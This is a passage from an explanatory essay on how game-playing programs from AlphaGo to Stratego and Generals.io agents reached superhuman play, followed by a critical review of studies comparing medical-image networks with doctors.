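The search follows C, although the policy network gives it the lowest probability and A has a higher average. C has had few visits, so its average is still uncertain. If the new simulation returns 0.95, C's average rises to 0.25 and its score to 0.70, and the search follows C again. If it returns −0.65, C's average falls to 0.05 and its score to 0.50, and the search switches back to A.

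When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the value network evaluates it, and a fast, crude policy plays one rollout from there to the end of the game. AlphaGo averages the network's estimate with the rollout's result and adds the average to the record of every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits, which would be A in the example. Choosing by visits is less sensitive to a few freak results than choosing by the highest average.

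To test what each part contributed, the researchers removed some parts and played the resulting versions against each other, with about five seconds a move.

| Version on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program | 1929 |
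| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network with no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |

Adding the value network to the version with rollouts raised its Elo rating by 474 points, which predicts a score of about 94% against the version without the value network. None of the parts would have beaten Crazy Stone on its own.

The search unexpectedly worked better with the original policy network, trained on human moves, than with the version improved through self-play, even though the improved version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play concentrates on a single best move. They qualify this explanation with "presumably" because they found the result by testing and explained it afterwards.

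### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games they also played, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count.

According to Scientific American, Fan was not among the world's top 300 players. Lee Sedol studied the five published games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. He may well have judged those games correctly, but the program had changed by March 2016, when it beat him 4–1. Its networks were larger, and its value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, which were much better than games between policy networks without search.

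An upgraded version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. Later that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none, according to a University of Alberta course timeline. These results meet the strict standard for "superhuman", at least under normal match conditions. Researchers later built an attack that beats comparable programs by steering them into unusual positions.

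### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, explains that Go teachers recommend this move only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought that the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake.

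The policy network had given move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This figure is an estimate from a network trained on KGS games, not a count of players, though Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* describes it as the share of human players who would have chosen the move. It does show that AlphaGo was not copying a human habit. With c at 5 and P at 0.0001, the second term of the selection rule for an untried move is only 0.005 after 100 visits to the position and 0.5 after a million. On the published settings, the search would hardly have explored move 37 until it had run for a long time. After that, it must have kept returning to the move because the evaluations were good.

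The designers could therefore tell which part of the program had overridden which, but not why the positions after move 37 received good evaluations. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that many in the room could not explain the move. They spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the stone proved decisive about 100 moves later, and calls this "incredible foresight". The program may not have calculated nearly that far ahead. Its value network had learned from the final results of millions of games, so it could have recognized that a stone of this kind tends to be useful later, without predicting how.

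Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth, in which he played move 78 between two black stones. DeepMind put the chance of a human choosing this move at 1 in 10,000 as well. The search rarely visits moves with a low P, so it had hardly explored this one. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its chance of winning stayed at around 70% until about move 87, when it dropped sharply.

Silver cancelled the team's plans for the following day so that they could look for a fault in the program, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley that the "bug" was Lee's ingenious move. The code worked as written. The weakness was in what the networks had learned, and nobody could find it by reading the code. Three months later Aja Huang, another designer, said that the team had fixed the problem and that the new version kept its lead after move 78. The fix worked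 on the position that had exposed the weakness, but it did not show where other weaknesses might be.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The researchers also dropped the rollouts and the hand-made features. The new input was 17 grids showing each side's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. One network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks.

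Training starts from random weights. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and keeps two things from every position: the share of visits that each move received and the eventual winner. The network then learns to predict both, by gradient descent on this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share of the search's visits that went to it, and p is the probability the network gave it. The sum runs over all moves, and the term is smallest when p equals π. θ is the set of all the weights, and the last term slightly penalises large weights, which discourages memorising. The c here is 0.0001 and is a different constant from the c in the selection rule.

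In the earlier example with three moves, the search gave the moves 74, 19 and 7 of its 100 visits, so π is 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07, whereas the network had proposed 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The middle term is 0.77, and its minimum for this π is 0.72. If the player went on to win and v was 0.2, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. A training step would raise the probability of A, lower that of B, and raise the estimate for the position.

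The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes. Training adjusts the network's weights (about 23 million in the smaller version) so that it immediately proposes the moves the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The improved network makes the search stronger, which provides a better target for the next round of training.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

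Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The 100–0 score is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In the team's tests, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. For a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained the same network design on human games, and they report that the self-taught program beat this version within 24 hours of starting to learn.

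The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, getting 54.3% right to the self-taught network's 49.0%, but the self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. It had apparently learned to play well, but differently from humans. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study. It mastered ladders late, though they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

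All of this came from watching the program's games at different stages. The published comparisons include no match between AlphaGo Zero and a leading human player. The claim that it is superhuman rests on its 100–0 and 89–11 wins over programs that had beaten the best people, and those scores make the claim hard to doubt.

### AlphaZero and the argument about Stockfish

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, did not use this symmetry and allowed for draws, so that the same method could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with the same loss function and nearly the same settings.

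| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure repeated in headlines. Its self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, and nine hours of that would have taken a single TPU about five years.

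Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero needed fewer because its network judges a position better than a weighted sum of features does, and its Monte Carlo tree search tends to cancel out the network's occasional large errors by averaging over many positions. Minimax bases its choice on one final position, so a single large error can decide the move.

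Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Both programs had a fixed minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that these choices made the score not very meaningful. He added that the version was a year old and that its developers had hardly tested it with so many threads. Others pointed out that the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

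DeepMind answered in *Science* in December 2018 with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a book of prepared openings.

AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 52 points. Longer games produce more draws, which explains some of the drop, but the critics were probably right that the original settings had exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage. Any critics who thought Stockfish was the stronger program were wrong, since AlphaZero still won the second match.

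DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat the match. Volunteers rebuilt the method from the published papers as Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer championship in 2019. Stockfish is the strongest descendant of the Deep Blue approach. Its developers added a small, fast neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2024, so it now evaluates positions with learned weights too.

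### MuZero, and what people still designed

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns this step too. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second uses a hidden state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and any points scored. A third estimates the move probabilities and the value from a hidden state. Training adjusts all three together so that, over five imagined moves, their predictions match what happened in the game and what the search recommended.

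MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using a smaller network to evaluate each position. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program in 42. MuZero searched without a copy of the rules, but its training still depended on them, because the software that ran the games determined the winner and supplied the list of legal moves in the current position.

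The table shows which parts people wrote and which came from training.

| Part | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | written | written | written | written |
| Effect of an imagined move | written | written | written | learned |
| Features of the position | written | partly written | learned | learned |
| Which moves to examine | written | learned, first from people | learned from self-play | learned from self-play |
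| Value of a position | written | learned, plus rollouts | learned | learned |

People also chose the number of layers, the loss and the amount of search in each of the learning programs. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, "without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play well.

Anyone can inspect the parts marked "written", and they contribute a great deal to the program's strength. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5185 with its search. Without it, the rating was 3055, a little below that of the version that beat Fan Hui. A designer can also print the record of any search. Silver and colleagues did this for one move in an informal game against Fan, showing each candidate's probability, number of visits and average evaluations, along with the continuation the program predicted. Fan replied differently, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted move.

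The record of the search, however, ends at numbers from the networks. Deep Blue's engineers could break down a position's score into pawns, open files and king safety, whereas AlphaGo's designers could trace a position's value only to millions of unlabeled weights. Researchers have since found some familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero. MuZero's search tree is also hard to read, because Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its hidden states to match real positions. The tree that leads to a move need not contain any board that a person could look at.

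## How far has superhuman play spread beyond Go and chess?

Both players see the whole board in Go, chess and shogi, but players lack some information in poker, Stratego and most video games. The search used by AlphaGo and AlphaZero fails in those games unless it accounts for what each player knows.

### Why hidden information breaks tree search

Rock-paper-scissors shows why search is harder when players can't see each other's moves. A minimax search like Deep Blue's assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. Every move loses to some reply, so the search values them all at −1. This is wrong, because the opponent can't choose a reply to a move she hasn't seen. If the search instead assumes that the opponent picks at random, every move is worth 0. The program may then play rock every time, and a real opponent will soon notice and play paper.

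What rock is worth depends on how often the player chooses it. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent's average gain is

s − p with rock, r − s with paper, p − r with scissors

These three numbers add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent profits by playing that move. They are all zero only if r, p and s are each 1/3. When both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least an even result on average, provided the players swap seats if one seat has an advantage. The strategy does not exploit weaknesses, though, so it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In larger games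 it usually wins, because opponents make outright mistakes.

In poker, a search cannot calculate the value of a bluff without accounting for what the player would have done with every other hand. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100 more on the last round. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance at 200, so calling with a middling hand breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold such a hand if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often.

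Self-play has a related weakness. A program that learns only to beat its latest version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so that each version beats the last but the program never improves.

### Poker, mostly without neural networks

The main remedy in poker was counterfactual regret minimisation, which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself and records, at each decision, how much more each alternative would have won, which is called regret. It then favours the alternatives with the largest accumulated regret. The latest strategy may still cycle without settling, but in two-player games the average of all the strategies so far approaches an equilibrium.

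DeepStack, which a Canadian and Czech team published in 2017, combined this method with neural networks. It looked a few actions ahead, then used a network to estimate the value of every hand a player might hold. The network's inputs included the probability of each possible hand for both players, which an ordinary value network for Go doesn't need. DeepStack played 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against 33 professionals. Eleven of them finished the planned 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those by a statistically significant margin.

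In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em across 120,000 hands. Dharna and colleagues list it among the successes of deep reinforcement learning, but it used no neural network. It computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game, worked out the details during play, and overnight filled gaps that its opponents had found. Even without deep learning, it evidently surprised experts with "overbets", bets much larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time.

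Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its results rather than a theorem. It also used regret minimisation and search. Training took eight days on one 64-core server without graphics processors and cost about $150 at cloud prices.

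### StarCraft II and Dota 2, with restrictions

The computer games StarCraft II and Dota 2 require players to make thousands of decisions in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded human games. It then trained in a league that kept old versions of the networks as opponents and included some networks trained only to find weaknesses in others.

In December 2018, early versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professionals 5–0 each, but they could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, won a later game against a version that used a camera. For the 2019 publication, DeepMind kept the camera and capped the program at 22 actions every five seconds. AlphaStar then ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, which is grandmaster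 level but not strictly superhuman.

OpenAI Five has a better claim to superhuman play, though only in a reduced version of Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and the program received the game state as numbers instead of reading a screen. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, though 29 teams beat it at least once.

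### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece usually reveals its rank only when it fights. The game has more than 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements and can last hundreds of moves. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina of MIT says that methods developed for poker could not handle so many possibilities.

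DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search, using a network that proposes moves directly. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that it also makes no explicit guess at the opponent's pieces, because early in a game such guesses would be ineffective "if not impossible". To stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, training adds a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) describes how the network learns until it settles on a solution to this modified game, that solution becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

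DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on Gravon, a Stratego website, and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking, but third place on one site is not superhuman. It did learn to bluff. In one game it chased a colonel with a low-ranking scout, and its human opponent mistook the scout for the highest-ranking piece and lost a spy trying to trap it.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a superhuman Stratego program that brought search back. One network arranges the pieces, a second moves them, and a third estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program generates a set of likely arrangements and tries out its own moves in them, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026).

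In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Its 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although with only 20 games the true lead could be anywhere from about 170 to 600. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) also reports that Ataraxos won 39 games and lost 2 against top players at the world championship.

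The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. In theory, a true equilibrium strategy loses nothing by staying fixed, but nobody has shown that Ataraxos plays one. The series therefore did test the program, though less severely than an opponent trained specifically to find its flaws would.

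| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play | no | yes |
| Estimate of hidden pieces | no | yes |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus 4 for the third network |
| Training time | two to three months | one week, plus four days |
| Estimated cost | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The cost of training fell by a factor of at least 375. The Ataraxos team estimated DeepNash's cost using recent prices. Both figures cover one complete training run and exclude earlier failed experiments, but differences in accounting can't explain such a large gap.

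### Generals.io: almost plain self-play

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked how much of this machinery a program needs. Generals.io is an online war game with half-second turns, in which two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only their own cells and the neighbouring ones.

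The agent has 15 million weights. It learned only from who won, without human games, a league or points for partial success. This signal is almost useless at first, because a random player hardly ever finds the enemy general. The researchers therefore started the generals two to six cells apart and widened the distance in five stages. They also rewarded the agent for keeping its moves varied and, for actual play, used a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. This average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average retains skills against styles of play that the latest version no longer encounters.

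After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public Generals.io ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first margin is too large to be luck, but the second is weaker evidence, since two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. The agent is superhuman at the game as people play it. However, Generals.io has several thousand active players, so its best humans come from a much smaller pool than chess champions do, and playing at half a second a turn probably suits a program.

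Search is still useful. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, used new search methods to beat the world's best at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Progress toward superhuman play has been slower in bridge and Diplomacy. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), a program beat bridge champions in 2022, but only in a version without the bidding. In Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online league, and its creator described it as human-level.

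### Chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million weights. For training data, they took 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move in each position, producing about 15 billion scores. The network learned to predict these scores and plays the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. Lichess ratings are not comparable with official ones, and the network's training still depended on search because Stockfish used it to produce the scores.

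Later the same year, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported matching this strength with a thirtieth of the computation, using a transformer better suited to the chessboard. Other researchers found that such networks play worse when the pieces start in shuffled positions.

In October 2026 a Princeton team released Queen, a language model with 4 billion weights that contains a network from Leela Chess Zero and writes down a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives ratings of 2987 for the Leela network and 2697 for Queen. Without Leela, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all of Queen's skill therefore comes from the Leela network, which produces no explanations. The reasons Queen writes for a strong move, however fluent, do not show that they are why the Leela network rated the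 move highly.

### Language models at the board

General language models are much weaker at chess than the specialised programs. In 2025 the data-science site Kaggle ran an exhibition tournament in which models received the game as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the site's chess rankings, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* noted a large improvement over the previous generation.

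Language models usually go wrong at chess by losing track of the board. ChessBench (2026) measures this on a scale where anyone who knows the rules scores about 1. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. Models moved pieces through other pieces or put kings on forbidden squares, and they played at novice level. Their play improved sharply when software kept track of the position for them, which suggests that poor memory for the board hides some of their chess ability. Developers have released newer models since July, so current models may score higher.

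### Cheaper training, but little more explanation

MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) describes a study of games with hidden information by Max Rudolph and colleagues. They found that on standard test games, carefully tuned general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make moves more probable if they led to better results, match or beat specialised algorithms built on game theory. Most researchers had assumed for years that such games needed the specialised algorithms. The large programs have also moved towards general-purpose methods.

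| Program | Main guard against going in circles | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | league of specialised opponents | 44 days, 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | a fifth of games against old versions | ten months, hundreds of graphics processors |
| DeepNash (2022) | penalty for leaving a reference strategy | two to three months, 1,024 TPU nodes |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | reward for varied moves, averaged weights | seven days, four graphics processors |

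Only the two Stratego programs allow a direct comparison of cost, because the others play different games, and Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II. But a university group can now train a superhuman program in a week, using methods that can be described in one page.

A short training method does not make the resulting network readable. Farina told RMF24 (*Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, 2026) that people must be able to assess the basis of a model's decisions before they use such systems outside games, and that there is a long way to go. His team can describe how Ataraxos plays. For example, it uses some popular bluffs less often than professionals do and keeps pieces that they tend to sacrifice early. These are observations of its games, like those DeepMind made of AlphaGo Zero.

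Straka and colleagues examined their network's 56 attention heads, the components of a transformer that control which parts of the input it draws on. Most had no clear meaning, and many seemed to change function when the game entered a new phase. One head, however, tracked the likely position of the enemy general. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, this head put its greatest weight on the correct one of the map's 64 blocks in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers did not establish whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

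## Have neural networks surpassed doctors at reading medical images?

Researchers have to decide what counts as the right answer for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, before they can compare a network with a doctor. The image doesn't come with an answer, whereas the rules of a game determine who won. The researchers' choice limits what "better than doctors" can mean.

### Adapting a network and choosing the right answers

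Most medical image networks began as classifiers of ordinary photographs. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, transfer learning. The Stanford group took a Google network already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer, which chose among ImageNet's categories, with one that had an output for each of 757 groups of skin diseases. They then trained all the layers further on about 127,000 pictures of skin. Because the network already responded to edges, textures and colours, it needed fewer medical pictures than a network with random weights would. People supplied the names of the diseases but no description of what a melanoma looks like.

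The right answers for a test usually come from biopsies, follow-up or a panel of doctors. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, is the most reliable of the three, but doctors biopsy only spots that already worry them. A test set of biopsied skin spots therefore leaves out most of the harmless moles that dermatologists see.

The result depends on the length of follow-up, which is the time researchers wait to see who turns out to have the disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. The program's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only the cancers found by the original screening, but 54% when they added those found over the next 39 months. The first figure overstates the program's ability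 because it includes only cancers that doctors had already spotted.

Treating the majority opinion of a panel of doctors as the correct diagnosis is the quickest solution but the weakest, because a network that spots disease most of the panel missed is marked wrong. A network can still outscore individual doctors on such a test by agreeing with the majority more often than they do.

### The studies behind the claim

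The claim that networks match or beat doctors rests largely on reader studies, in which doctors and a program judge the same stored cases outside normal practice. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The program had to find cases serious enough to refer to a specialist. The team at Google trained ten copies of a network with 22 million weights on 128,175 eye photographs that 54 doctors had graded, then averaged the copies' results.

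On the larger of two test sets, the program's AUC was 0.991. At the threshold meant for screening, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4%. About 8% of the photographs showed disease that needed a referral, so in 1,000 photographs the program would catch 78 of the 80 cases and raise 61 false alarms.

Eight ophthalmologists graded this test set. Their majority vote was treated as the correct answer, and the network was compared with their individual grades. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs that the majority considered serious. The network performed about as well as these doctors, and Gulshan and colleagues did not claim more than that. The comparison left out 1,158 photographs, about 12% of the total, because their quality was too poor to grade. Gulshan and colleagues could not fully explain how the network graded the photographs, writing that "the exact features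 being used are still unknown".

Esteva and colleagues compared their network with dermatologists using more reliable diagnoses, because a biopsy had confirmed every one. At least 21 dermatologists looked at each set of pictures and decided whether to biopsy or treat the spot or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three sets, and most of the dermatologists' combinations of sensitivity and specificity fell below its curve. However, the set of ordinary photographs of moles and melanomas had only 33 melanomas, so missing one more would lower the sensitivity by 3 percentage points. The dermatologists also could not touch the spot or ask whether it had grown. Esteva and colleagues claimed only "dermatologist-level" performance in their title, which is a fair description of the result.

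Another Stanford group, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), made a stronger claim. They reported in *CheXNet* that their network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, using the F1 score. This score is the harmonic mean of the sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct, an average that stays low if either number is low. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one scored 0.442.

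This test had no independent right answers, because nobody checked which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the other three and the network, and the network against all four radiologists. The F1 score for two readers is the same whichever of them counts as correct, so it measured how much they agreed. The published averages imply that two radiologists had an average F1 score of about 0.37 with each other, while the network averaged 0.435 with a radiologist. The network therefore gave more typical answers than the radiologists did.

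The network's training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, were also poor. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked at the X-rays themselves and found the pneumonia label correct in only 50–60% of the cases he reviewed. This is partly because pneumonia is hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone. The same cloudy patch may or may not be diagnosed as pneumonia, depending on whether the patient has a fever and a cough. Oakden-Rayner also warned that a network can score well on a test whose labels have the same faults as its training labels.

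Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) used a sounder design on some of the same X-rays. A panel of radiologists set the right answers, and four other radiologists served as the comparison. The networks matched those four on all the findings tested, so the earlier claim of superiority had come from the weaker test. Researchers later discovered that some networks that read X-rays or skin images also relied on shortcuts, which are features unrelated to the disease.

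The best-known claim of superiority concerns breast cancer. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared an earlier version of Google's program with the decisions doctors had made in practice, using biopsies and follow-up to determine the correct answers. In the United States, the program's rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower and its rate of missed cancers 9.4 points lower. In Britain the differences were only 1.2 and 2.7 points. British readers have to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, about ten times the American minimum, which may explain some of the gap between the countries. The British figures also compare the program with only the first of two readers. The program was about as good as the two readers' joint decision.

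McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study in which six American radiologists read 500 mammograms. The program's AUC was 0.740, and the radiologists averaged 0.625.

### What the reviews concluded

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of medical images. Only 14 tested a network and doctors on the same cases from a source outside the training data. In those 14, the networks averaged 87.0% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity, and the doctors averaged 86.4% and 90.5%. These differences are well within the margin of error. In Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease* (2019), radiologist Tessa Cook doubted that anyone could rank a model above a human while researchers still disagreed about what counts as agreement.

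Myura Nagendran and colleagues examined 81 non-randomised comparisons for the *BMJ* in 2020. In 61 of them, according to the abstract, the program was at least as good as doctors. Yet only nine studies planned the test before collecting their cases, and only six took place in a real clinic. The typical study compared the program with four experts, which is too few to represent doctors in general.

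The most sceptical review, by Karoline Freeman and colleagues, covered breast screening and also appeared in the *BMJ* (2021). It found three large studies that compared programs with radiologists' original decisions. Of the 36 programs in these studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. Most of the 36 were entries in one open competition, so the count doesn't show how good the best programs were. In five small laboratory studies, however, every program was more accurate than the average radiologist.

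Freeman and colleagues also looked at programs that set aside low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist has to read them. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, a later review, cites them as showing that programs could safely exclude 45% to 53% of women. The review omits that, in the three studies behind those figures, the programs would also have discarded 10%, 4% and 0% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

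Programs have beaten doctors in the laboratory but lost to, or tied with, decisions made in the clinic. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes this pattern in a review of 16 studies. In reader studies of ordinary mammograms, programs had an average AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81, but the two were about equal when researchers compared programs with radiologists' original readings of mammograms from consecutive women. In a reader study, radiologists see far more cancers than usual, often without the patient's earlier mammograms, and no patient's treatment depends on their answers. Some of the programs' lead in these studies probably comes from radiologists doing worse than they do at work.

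*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compares an AI program unusually directly with clinical decisions. The researchers set the program's threshold so that its specificity matched the first reader's, 97.6%. At that threshold, the program's sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the first reader.

Google's newer program did better than this in the British study of 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and was also higher than that of the two readers' joint decision. For every 1,000 women, the program flagged about 65 and found 9.3 cancers, while the first reader flagged 55 and found 7.5. This is good evidence that a program can find more cancers than one doctor in routine screening, though with more false alarms. Some of the program's successes may have been luck, because it flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between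 screenings but marked the exact spot in only 58% of those.

### Thailand and London

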